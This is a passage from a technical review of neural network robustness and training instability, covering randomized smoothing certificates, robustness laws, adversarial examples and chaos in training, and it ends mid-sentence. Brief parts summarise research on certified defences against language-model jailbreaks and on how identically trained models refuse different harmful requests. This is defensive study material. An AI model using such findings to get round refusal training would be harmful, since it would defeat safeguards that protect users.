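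$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$ the radius is $0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$, and with $p=0.9$ it is 0.64.

The formula remains valid with more than two classes, since the other classes have a total probability of $1-p$. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that comparing the winner with only the runner-up can give a larger radius.

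Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the program has to estimate a value that $p$ almost certainly exceeds. A finite sample therefore limits the radius, even if all the copies agree. With a permitted error rate of one in a thousand, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most $1.5\sigma$, and 100,000 copies at most $3.8\sigma$. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

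More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also lowers $p$ by obscuring the image. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to clean each noisy copy with a pretrained image-generating model before classifying it. The proof treats the cleaning and the classifier as one function, so it still holds if the cleaning is imperfect.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used this approach to certify 71 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, far more than *LipNeXt* certifies at a radius of 0.14. However, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and takes thousands of runs of the network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reached 92.0 per cent on MNIST at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8 for the best earlier method.

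Results for other kinds of distance are not directly comparable. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reported a certified accuracy of 77.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 for all changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 3, using a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. A change of that total size could move three colour values from one extreme to the other, or every value in the image by just a quarter of a level.

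### Certificates for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that you cannot add a little Gaussian noise to a word, because tokens come from a fixed list. One substitute is to blank out words at random and take a vote over many blanked versions, a method that *CluCERT* (2025) traces to 2021.

Suppose a text has 100 words, each version keeps 10 of them, and 99 per cent of versions get the same one of two labels. An attacker who changes one word affects only the 10 per cent of versions that keep it. Changing six words affects about 48 per cent. Even if all of these changed label, the original label would keep a majority, so the certificate covers any six replacements. Changing seven words affects 53 per cent, so the label is no longer guaranteed. The method requires a model that can label the text correctly from one word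 in ten, which is realistic for identifying an article's topic but not for assessing a legal argument.

*CluCERT* keeps only altered versions whose meaning matches the original, which gives stronger guarantees. It describes the use of smoothing for text as still limited. For models that read images, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the image, sorts the text answers into a few categories, and takes the vote over those categories. This can guarantee that an answer stays in its category, but its wording may still change completely.

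### Smooth fits need many parameters

Certificates concern networks that already exist. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gives a condition that any smooth network must meet if it fits noisy data closely. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, scaled so that typical inputs have length about 1, and a model with $p$ adjustable parameters. If the model's squared error on the training data is clearly below the noise level, so that it has fitted some of the noise, then with high probability

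$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits it.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single fixed function fits random labels. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes almost the same value nearly everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. The probability that it differs clearly from its average at a random input is only about $e^{-d/L^2}$. To match random labels of −1 and 1, the function has to differ from its average on a large share of the $n$ examples, and the probability of this is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $N$ candidate functions, the probability that any of them succeeds is at most $N$ times as large. A model with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like $e^p$ candidates, so fitting the labels requires $p$ to be at least about $nd/L^2$.

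MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. A model with 60,000 parameters, one per image, would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28. With a million parameters the bound falls to about 7, and with 47 million it falls to 1. The omitted factors make the absolute values unreliable, but the ratios show how much smoothness extra parameters could allow. Extra parameters do not guarantee that smoothness.

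Predictions for real images are much less certain, because the pixels of a photograph depend on one another, so $d$ should be a smaller, effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison "highly speculative". They estimate that a robust network for MNIST needs one to ten million parameters, but in an earlier experiment robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at only 200,000 parameters. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cite a study that puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which would lower the estimate to 560 million, fewer than the networks in *LipNeXt* have.

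The theorem covers only models that fit noise, so Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could avoid its conclusion by stopping training at the noise level. It also depends on isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a weaker lower bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$, which for MNIST allows a Lipschitz constant of about 1 with only 60,000 parameters.

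The steepest slope, $L$, may occur far from any real image, so Von Berg and colleagues proved a version of the law for the average distance between an input and the nearest decision boundary. If a classifier has about as many parameters as examples and fits better than the noise should allow, this distance is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. Keeping it large takes about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew as they widened the networks, which supports the direction of the law but not its exact form.

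### Accurate networks that must be unstable

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that, for certain classification problems, if the number of layers and units in a ReLU network is fixed and the dataset is large enough, every such network is either inaccurate or unstable. A network of another size can be both accurate and stable on the same data.

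In the problems used in the proof, the correct label depends only on the first input value, $x_1$. It alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that become narrower as $x_1$ falls towards zero. The data have one point in each stripe. In the data, the second input value, $x_2$, is 0 for every point with label 0 and a tiny number $\delta$ for every point with label 1. A very small network can therefore classify every point correctly by computing $x_2/\delta$. But a change of size $\delta$ in $x_2$ then flips its answer, although the correct label stays the same.

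To be stable, the network would have to follow the stripes. Setting the second value of each point to 0 moves no point by more than $\delta$ and puts all the points on a line. Along a line, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10 units consists of at most 11 straight pieces. If there are 33 points, one piece must contain at least three neighbouring points, with labels 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1. A straight piece cannot change direction, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The network therefore misclassifies a point either in the original data or after a change of at most $\delta$. No training method can prevent this, because the argument applies to every setting of the weights. A wider network has more pieces and can follow more stripes, which is why a stable network of another size exists.

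The theorem is correct, but the conditions are far from those of practical networks. The number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as

$$\big[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots\big]^{3/2},$$

where $N_1,N_2,\dots$ are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units this is about $10^{45}$, apart from a constant factor. Even the whole of ImageNet has only 14 million images. With fewer examples a network might still be unstable, but this theorem could not prove it.

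The changes are also extremely small. In the simplest version of the construction, with 33 points, the proof guarantees that the correct label stays the same only for changes up to about 0.00005, roughly a seventieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image. For randomly drawn data, the guaranteed distance shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. The labels of real cat and dog photographs don't alternate in ever narrower stripes, and a classifier that tolerated changes of a few brightness levels would satisfy most users.

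*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that, for some families of problems, a fixed architecture allows both stable and unstable networks with perfect accuracy on the data, and their weights can be almost identical. On nearly half of the data, almost any small change to the input makes the unstable networks fail. The error on training and validation data does not show which networks are stable.

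### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

*The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) studies a different obstacle, which arises in reconstructing an unknown signal $x$ from measurements $y=Ax$ that number fewer than the entries of $x$, as in a fast medical scan. Many signals fit the same measurements, so standard methods choose one whose entries have a small sum of absolute values.

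A simplified example has two unknowns and one measurement. Minimize $|x_1|+|x_2|$ subject to

$$x_1+(1+t)\,x_2=y,$$

where $t$ is a number close to zero that describes the scanner. If $t$ is positive, the solution is $(0,\,y/(1+t))$. If it is negative, the solution is $(y,0)$. In either case a trivial network gives the exact answer for every $y$, and it is stable, because it stretches a change in the measurement by a factor of about 1.

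It is difficult to determine which network is right because a computer can read only finitely many digits of $t$ before returning one. Suppose it reads 50 zeros after the decimal point and then returns a network. It would have returned the same network for $t=10^{-60}$ and for $t=-10^{-60}$. For $y=1$, the correct answers in these two cases are about 1.41 apart, so the error is 0.7 or more in at least one of them. Reading more digits only moves the problem to smaller values of $t$. Random guessing cannot succeed more than half the time in both cases.

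Under the full theorem, for any whole number $K$ above 2, there is a class of problems in which no deterministic algorithm can produce a network correct to $K$ digits, and no randomized algorithm can do so with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but the amount of training data it needs has no upper limit. For $K-2$ digits, a fixed number of samples is enough. The problems are well-conditioned by the usual standards of numerical computing, so checking their conditioning would not reveal the difficulty.

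Colbrook and colleagues also trained two kinds of network on such problems, with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. For $K=1$, the errors were 0.26 and 0.30, and they hardly changed when the precision of the data rose from 10 to 30 bits. For $K=6$, they were about 0.000002 and 0.000003. The barrier was present for both values of $K$, but an error of 0.000003 would rarely matter in a medical image. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether real scanners come close to the difficult cases at a low $K$.

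Colbrook and colleagues proved that neural networks for image reconstruction can often avoid instability. Under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks, called FIRENETs, whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers. The main condition is that two different plausible images never produce almost the same measurements. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, an earlier version of the work, explains why a condition like this is necessary. If two images differ by 1 and their measurements by only 0.01, any method that recovers both images, with or without a neural network, must amplify the difference between the measurements about a hundredfold.

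*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related theorem that, for a certain small architecture, no algorithm can always compute the weights that minimize the loss. This limitation is weaker because very different weights can represent almost the same function, and a user needs only the function.

### From special problems to deep learning in general

Bastounis and colleagues draw much wider conclusions. They write that accurate deep learning methods "inevitably become unstable" and that the standard framework, with its fixed architectures, contains no remedy. They think instability could be cured, but only with a different methodology, in which the size of the network depends on the data.

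In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) suggest why the stripes might resemble real problems. They imagine training images in which every fire truck comes with a small blue line. A network could score perfectly by detecting the line, but erasing the line would change its answer. They conjecture that training in general leads networks to such "false structures", which correlate with the right answer and are easier to learn but are unstable. This would explain why a nearly invisible change can mislead a network on most of its test images. They also say that no ordinary mathematical proof can establish the conjecture, so it has to rest on experiments.

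The theorems prove only that some problems force instability. There are infinitely many such problems, but this does not make them common, since almost any family of functions with one adjustable number is infinite. The universal claim cannot be right as it stands, because the best CIFAR-10 network in *LipNeXt* has a fixed architecture and classifies 81.7 per cent of the test images correctly with a proof of stability for each. The certified radius is small, and certified networks remain less accurate than the best uncertified ones, but these are observations about current methods and do not follow from the theorems.

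Medical imaging provides evidence that better design can reduce instability. In *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) started from two reconstruction networks with known instabilities. Their method computes what the scanner would have measured if the network's image were correct and subtracts this from the real measurements. It then reconstructs the remainder with the same network and adds the result to the image. The method repeats these steps, using a sparsity method to suppress artefacts in each round. The analysis assumes that the network's error is always smaller than the true signal, which they did not prove for every possible image. If the error is always less than half the size of the signal, ten rounds reduce the part of the error that the scanner can detect about a thousandfold. In their tests, the combined method resisted deliberate attacks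 and recovered small details that the networks alone had lost.

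## Experiments that change training by a tiny amount

Kwok and colleagues measured how far two real training runs separate, which we can't learn from the worst-case bounds on stochastic gradient descent. They copied a network partway through training and added a small random change to the weights of one copy. They trained both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images, on a computer set to give repeatable results. Two copies without any added change finished with identical weights, so every difference in the experiment came from the change and what training did to it.

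The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, a change equal to 0.01 per cent of the size of the network's random starting weights reliably led to a different solution. Changing a single weight was also enough, even though that change was much smaller than the noise that ordinary hardware produces.

### How to tell whether two solutions differ

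Two networks have reached different solutions, in this sense, if a loss barrier separates them. The barrier is the rise in the loss along the straight line from one set of weights, $w$, to the other, $w'$:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal L\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal L(w)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L(w')\Big].$$

On the loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$, the solutions $w=-1$ and $w=1$ both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them has a loss of 1/4, so the barrier is 1/4. If the barrier between two networks is near zero, they lie in the same valley, and averaging their weights gives another working network.

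Two networks can compute the same function even if there is a barrier between them. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $x$ and then by $y$, with the loss $\tfrac12(xy-1)^2$. The solutions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ compute the same function, but the loss at their midpoint, $(0,0)$, is ½. Larger networks have many such duplicates, because reordering the units of a layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged.

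Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for the reordering that brought the two copies' weights closest together, but this reordering did not lower the barriers. Although the search is only approximate, the same method lowered barriers between networks with different random starts in earlier work. Copies with a higher barrier also differed more in how their last layers responded to the same images. This is good evidence that the copies had learned different functions.

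### The sensitive phase at the start

The effect faded quickly as training progressed. Changes made after only 125 of the 25,000 training steps produced much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10 per cent produced any barrier.

The step size was still rising during those 125 steps because Kwok and colleagues used warm-up, which starts training with tiny steps and gradually increases them, here over the first 500 steps. A warm-up ten times as long lowered the barriers, and so did a wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights. Combining the two lowered them further, but changes at the very start still led to different solutions. Training was more sensitive under Adam, a common rule that scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients and their squares.

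Zhou, Yang and colleagues found a similar boundary in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). They changed the weights by about $10^{-7}$ at various times while training ResNet-20 and VGG-16, an older design without residual connections. The change caused high barriers and many different answers only if it came before a point between 100 and 500 steps for ResNet-20, or before about 2,500 steps for VGG-16. At around the same point, the influence that a training step on one image has on the outputs for other images stopped changing rapidly. Zhou and colleagues call the early phase chaotic, but they did not measure a Lyapunov exponent.

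In an older paper, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained groups of identical 14-layer networks that received different random noise only from a certain epoch onwards. Noise that began after 50 of the 500 epochs made the final accuracies vary almost as much as noise from the start. This seems to contradict the idea of an early sensitive phase, but the noise continued until the end of training and kept pushing the networks apart, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once. The two experiments also used different measures, and networks in the same valley can still classify some images differently, which is enough to make their accuracies vary.

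Summers and Dinneen also found that changing one weight by one bit never altered a linear model's predictions, but that adding one hidden layer was enough to produce instability. The linear model's loss is convex, so the first result agrees with Hardt and colleagues' stability proof for smooth convex losses.

### Fine-tuning and language models

Fine-tuning is further training on a new task after pre-training on another. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers were more stable during fine-tuning the longer they had been pre-trained. For a 50-layer network fully pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, barriers rounded to zero even after changes of 1 per cent.

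Language models did not always follow this pattern. Versions of BERT with 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training were each fine-tuned on five tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. On one of those two, it was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, with 91 per cent against 84 for the version with the least pre-training, so the instability was not a sign of poor learning. More pre-training also made OLMo, an open language model with about a billion weights, less stable in fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Each of these results is an average of only two runs, and nobody has established the cause.

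Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, pre-trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At ten points they made a copy, changed its weights by a nominal $10^{-5}$ and trained both versions on the same batches for another 200 steps. After the change at step 2,000, the two versions' updates ended up differing by 96 per cent of an update's length, compared with only 4 per cent after the change at step 4,000. Two unrelated updates of equal length would differ by about 141 per cent, so even after the change at step 2,000 both versions were still moving in partly the same direction.

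Changing Adam's running averages had about as much effect as changing the weights. Two networks with identical weights can therefore diverge if their training histories differ, and a full description of the training state has to include the averages.

In three separate runs, the sensitive point came at steps 1,500, 2,000 and 3,500, long after the first per cent of training. These results are compatible with the experiments on image classifiers, because Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers, and their copies may have stayed in the same valley. The step size explains much of the pattern. Across the ten points, its correlation with the final separation was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score Liu and colleagues designed. Late points may look stable mainly because the steps were small by then.

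### Whether training is chaotic

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies a small difference between two copies of a network by $|1-\eta\lambda|$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (2022), treat the logarithm of this factor as a one-step Lyapunov exponent. It is positive when $\lambda$ exceeds the stability limit $2/\eta$ or when $\lambda$ is negative, meaning the loss curves downwards, as on top of a ridge. In their small image classifiers, curvature above $2/\eta$ was almost absent for most of training, so nearly all the positive exponents came from negative curvature.

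Herrmann and colleagues then computed every curvature at every training step and removed the part of each update that lay along directions of negative curvature. The networks got stuck at much lower accuracy. Removing the part along directions of positive curvature did little harm. They conclude that chaos is inherent in this kind of training, though they use "chaotic" to mean only that training is sensitive to its starting point.

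The experiment shows that training needs the directions in which copies of a network separate, but the separation may be only a side effect and not something that helps the network learn. On a ridge with the loss $-\tfrac12w^2$, each step multiplies both $w$ and the difference between two copies by $1+\eta$. A network cannot descend from the ridge without this separation, so removing the direction also prevents the descent.

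*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* relates exponents to training speed. Its main experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on MNIST, using the whole dataset at every step and a constant step size. At small step sizes, no starting point led to exponential separation. Positive exponents appeared at step sizes between 1 and 10. Training reached 90 per cent accuracy in the fewest steps at a step size of about 7.5, where almost every starting point had a positive exponent. Similar patterns appeared with other networks and datasets, although the accuracy target for CIFAR-10 was only 30 per cent.

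A larger step size can increase both training speed and sensitivity, so this correlation does not show that chaos speeds up training. In Hofmann's wide linear networks, step sizes slightly above the stability limit sped up training without any chaos.

Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither the distance between the copies' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. Their step size peaked at 0.1, far below 7.5, but the two values can't be compared directly because the effect of a step size depends on its size relative to the curvature, which differs between networks.

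The time scales differ even more. At a step size of 10, the exponential phase in the MNIST network was short, but it multiplied differences by roughly 700 million before they stopped growing. A similar 30-step burst would take up about 0.1 per cent of a 25,000-step run and be easy to miss in a plot of it.

The other experiments also show signs of such a burst. The distances that Kwok and colleagues plotted were almost the same for all sizes of initial change, which means that training must amplify a change a thousand times smaller about a thousand times more. In the one-bit experiment, Summers and Dinneen saw the accuracies of two networks differ by 10 percentage points after three epochs, or about 300 steps. Both results fit rapid growth that soon levels off, but neither shows that the early growth was exponential.

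Herrmann and colleagues observed both stages. The exponents they measured were positive early in training and then fell towards zero. An early burst of growth alone would produce this decline, because the exponent is an average over all the steps so far. If a difference grows by a factor of $10^8$ in 100 steps and then stops growing, the exponent is 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.0018 after 10,000. The researchers also followed pairs of networks that started 0.1 apart. The distance between them kept growing slowly even after the accuracy had levelled off, and it fitted the formula $\sqrt{at^2+bt}$, which combines a steady drift with a random walk.

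The choice of measure matters too. Adding up the absolute differences between weights gives nearly the same long-run exponent as taking the straight-line distance, but a barrier measures something else. In the fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, initial changes of 0.001 and 1 per cent led to final distances of about 39 and 40, yet the barriers were zero to two decimal places, because the copies had moved far apart within the same valley of the loss surface.

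So the results conflict much less than the wording suggests. Small differences can grow exponentially for a short time, especially with large steps, but the copies separate much more slowly afterward. None of the experiments demonstrates chaos in the strict sense. Even with a constant step size and no noise, the distance between two copies could grow and then level off either because both are moving irregularly or because they have settled at different solutions.

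### Similar accuracy, different answers

In Liu and colleagues' language model, the change at step 2,000 hardly affected the average loss. But after 200 more steps, the two versions preferred a different next token at 35.7 per cent of positions and gave different answers to 16.2 per cent of benchmark questions. On a sample of 200 two-choice questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed, 14 from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed at 56 per cent.

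Many of the changes occurred where the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens, was small. Swapping two nearly equal candidates hardly affects the average loss. A model that scores 56 per cent on two-choice questions is not far above guessing, so it probably has many near-ties. The effect was much smaller in a later OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights, where about 2.3 per cent of the preferred tokens changed.

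Slowing down training around the sensitive points cut the disagreement in the small model from 35.7 to 0.83 per cent. It also raised the loss by 0.11, which raised the perplexity by about 12 per cent. Using the size of the gradient instead of the sensitivity score to choose when to slow down cut the disagreement to 0.76 per cent, so the slowing itself probably caused most of the reduction.

Simple statistics can explain why averages stay so steady. Two of the networks that differed by one bit at the start gave different answers for 1,060 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If chance decided independently which network was right on each of these images, their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by at most about $\sqrt{1060}\approx33$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.23 percentage points in a single network's accuracy. The measured value was 0.21, so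 the individual differences cancelled about as much as they would if they were independent.

By the same calculation, a gain of 0.2 points from one training run is weak evidence for a new method. Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces this variation, as it does in bagging. Summers and Dinneen found that two such averages, each over ten networks, disagreed on only 2.9 per cent of the images. Averaging five snapshots from a single run, taken each time the step size had fallen to zero, reduced the disagreement to 6.1 per cent without extra training.

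D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in other ways. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues' finding that models trained with different seeds can differ in individual predictions and measures of bias despite nearly equal accuracy. It also cites other studies in which such models generalized differently to unfamiliar data.

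Chang and colleagues repeated the pre-training of a language model with a billion weights from the same seed, then gave all the models the same safety training. The correlation between models in which harmful requests they refused was 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for models pre-trained from different seeds. The correlation was 0.985 for models that shared a single pre-training run and differed only in the order of the later training examples.

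## Experiments that change the input of a trained network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could compute changes to a test image that were too small for people to see but made a trained image classifier give a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also misled networks with a different number of layers or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

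### Accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. On CIFAR-10, the usual test lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary network fails this test completely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports one such network that correctly classified 94.78 per cent of the unaltered images and none of the attacked ones.

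The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images and trains the network on the results. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 such networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each network with the same set of four attacks. These were the most robust in mid-2026:

| Images | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
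| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels in every value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels in every value | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels in every value | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist. Recent papers mostly compare training methods on smaller networks, which score lower. On the 8-level CIFAR-10 test, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45 per cent for an 18-layer network, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists defences from 2025 and 2026 that reach 48 to 50 per cent with a larger network. All these figures are upper limits, since a stronger attack might succeed where the standard attacks fail.

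Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Where Bunzel could compare networks of identical design, the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less on CIFAR-100.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of this trade-off to the last layer, which usually scores a class by multiplying the image's features by a vector for that class. In an ImageNet network, the average angle between the features and the correct class's vector was 67 degrees. At that angle, a 10 per cent change in the features can change the score by 25 per cent. If the score is instead the distance to a typical member of the class, the same change alters it by only about 10 per cent. These percentages alone don't prove that distance scores are safer, because the network's choice of class depends on the gap between scores, and an image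 may be almost equally far from several classes. A CIFAR-10 network with distance scores did resist small attacks better, even without adversarial training, but such scores separate the classes less well.

### The worst direction and a random one

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it does not require many layers. Take a score $w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$ and allow a change of $\epsilon$ in each input. The worst change raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so all the effects add up. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel. The score then moves by

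$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i| \quad\text{in the worst case, and typically by}\quad \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\quad\text{at random.}$$

If all the weights are equally large, an attack moves the score $\sqrt d$ times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, where $d$ is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ratio is about 55. To match an attack that changes each value by 8 levels, random noise would have to change each value by about 440 levels, but the largest possible change is 255.

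For small input changes, the Jacobian of a deep network plays the same role as the weights of a linear model. A network can therefore be very stable under random noise and still fail under every attack. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures growth in the direction where small changes grow most, and a random change may not turn towards that direction in a single pass through a few layers.

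Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric reason why the worst direction is so dangerous. They started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until the network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary network, the adjusted images still looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas photographs of a single class vary mainly in about 10. A class that extends in almost every direction is likely to have a member close to any image. Across 18 networks, the adjusted images tended to vary in fewer directions when robust accuracy was higher, but they still varied in about 250 for the most robust networks.

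This correlation is weak evidence for the proposed cause. If a tiny adjustment is enough to reach a class, the adjusted images are still almost identical to the original noise, which varies in every direction. The network's sensitivity could therefore cause the large number of directions.

### Exponents of a trained classifier

Storm and colleagues mapped how sensitivity varies from one input to another. They used fully connected networks, in which layer $\ell$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_\ell$ and applies $\tanh$ to each result. A small difference is multiplied by the same matrix and then by the slopes of $\tanh$ at the current values, which form a diagonal matrix $D_\ell$. The finite-time exponent comes from the Jacobian of all $L$ layers,

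$$J=D_LW_L\cdots D_2W_2\,D_1W_1.$$

The weights are the same for every input, but the slopes are not, so each input has its own exponent.

The first task was to separate 40,000 points in a plane into two classes divided by a circular border. In narrow, deep networks, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the border, and the direction of greatest stretching pointed across it. The one-unit network $\tanh(10x)$, which separates negative from positive numbers, shows the same pattern. It stretches small differences tenfold at the border, $x=0$, and shrinks them about tenfold at $x=0.3$.

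Deeper networks had sharper ridges, but the total stretching on the ridge levelled off. Training only has to clearly separate the outputs of neighbouring points from opposite classes, and further stretching brings no benefit. The exponent per layer on the ridge therefore falls towards zero as networks get deeper, whereas in a chaotic system it would approach a positive constant.

Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network with 16 layers of 20 units that classified MNIST digits with 98.88 per cent accuracy. The exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger for images in between, and the network made more mistakes on images with large exponents. When an attack gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the border between the two classes and fell after the image crossed it.

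A classifier has to change its answer somewhere, so its sensitivity has a minimum. If a network outputs −1 for one image and 1 for another at a distance $D$, its slope must be at least $2/D$ somewhere on the line between them. Training can move this sensitivity or spread it out, but cannot remove it. However, the minimum can be quite low, such as 0.4 for two images at a distance of 5. This minimum can't explain adversarial examples, because people classify the altered images correctly, so the task does not require an answer that changes so easily.

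The sensitivity does not have to be greatest at the border either. In wide networks the ridges disappeared, because the hidden layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the last layer could separate them alone. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, proved that the pattern also depends on the loss and on which output one measures. For two equally common classes that form round Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ideal probability of the second class is

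$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha r}},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the border, negative on the first class's side, and $\alpha$ measures how well separated the clouds are. The slope of $p$ is greatest at the border. But the score from which the network computes $p$ is simply $\alpha r$ if training uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Its slope is the same everywhere, so an input far from the border is safe because of its large margin and not because of low sensitivity. Squared error, which Storm and colleagues used for the circle, does produce a ridge in the score.

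With three classes, even the probabilities can be less sensitive on a border than just beside it. In the symmetric case that Panahi and colleagues analysed, this happens near the point where all three classes meet, on the part of the border where the two leading classes each have a probability below 0.379. Hidden layers can also stretch differences that have no effect on the last layer's output. In a small network trained to separate two interlocking half-moons, at 19 per cent of the test points the hidden layers stretched differences more than they did at the nearest point on the border. A large exponent is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not reliably locate the border.

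### Penalizing exponents in training

If large exponents make a classifier vulnerable, training could penalize them. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, tried this on networks whose state changes continuously, like a residual network with very many small updates. The state moves for 10 units of time under a learned rule, and a last layer then reads off the class. They added a penalty to the loss,

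$$\gamma\cdot\text{average of }\max\{\lambda_{T_1},\,0.05\},$$

where $\lambda_{T_1}$ is the largest exponent over the first $T_1$ units of time, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Penalizing all 10 units lowered the exponents almost everywhere but hardly changed the predictions, because the last layer, which the penalty does not cover, compensated for the weaker stretching. Penalizing only the first 2 units worked better. On the half-moon data, part of the ridge disappeared and the band of uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, widened, while the network still separated the two classes. A second network, with five learned rules in succession, gave a similar result when the penalty covered the first 6 units.

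Kuehn and Wöhrer count the wider band as a gain in robustness, because an attacked input near the border is now more likely to get an uncertain answer, which a user could check, than a confident wrong one. But an attack succeeds once it moves the input across the border, and a wider band does not by itself move the border farther away. They do not report accuracy under attack, and their data have only two dimensions, where the worst direction for a perturbation is hardly worse than a random one. The experiment is therefore evidence of fewer confident mistakes near the border, but not of higher robust accuracy.

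The penalty also adds computation to training, because the program has to work out how the Jacobian depends on the weights, which requires a second backward pass through the penalized part. This extra computation grows with the square of $T_1$, so covering 2 units takes about a twenty-fifth as much as covering all 10.

### Rounding inside a language model

The exponents above describe a network as an exact function, but a computer rounds at nearly every operation. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied input changes small enough for the rounding to matter. They tested two language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using 32-bit numbers in the main experiments.

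A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Islam and colleagues shifted the embedding $x$ by a distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$. They then measured how far this moved the final hidden state $f$, the list of numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next token:

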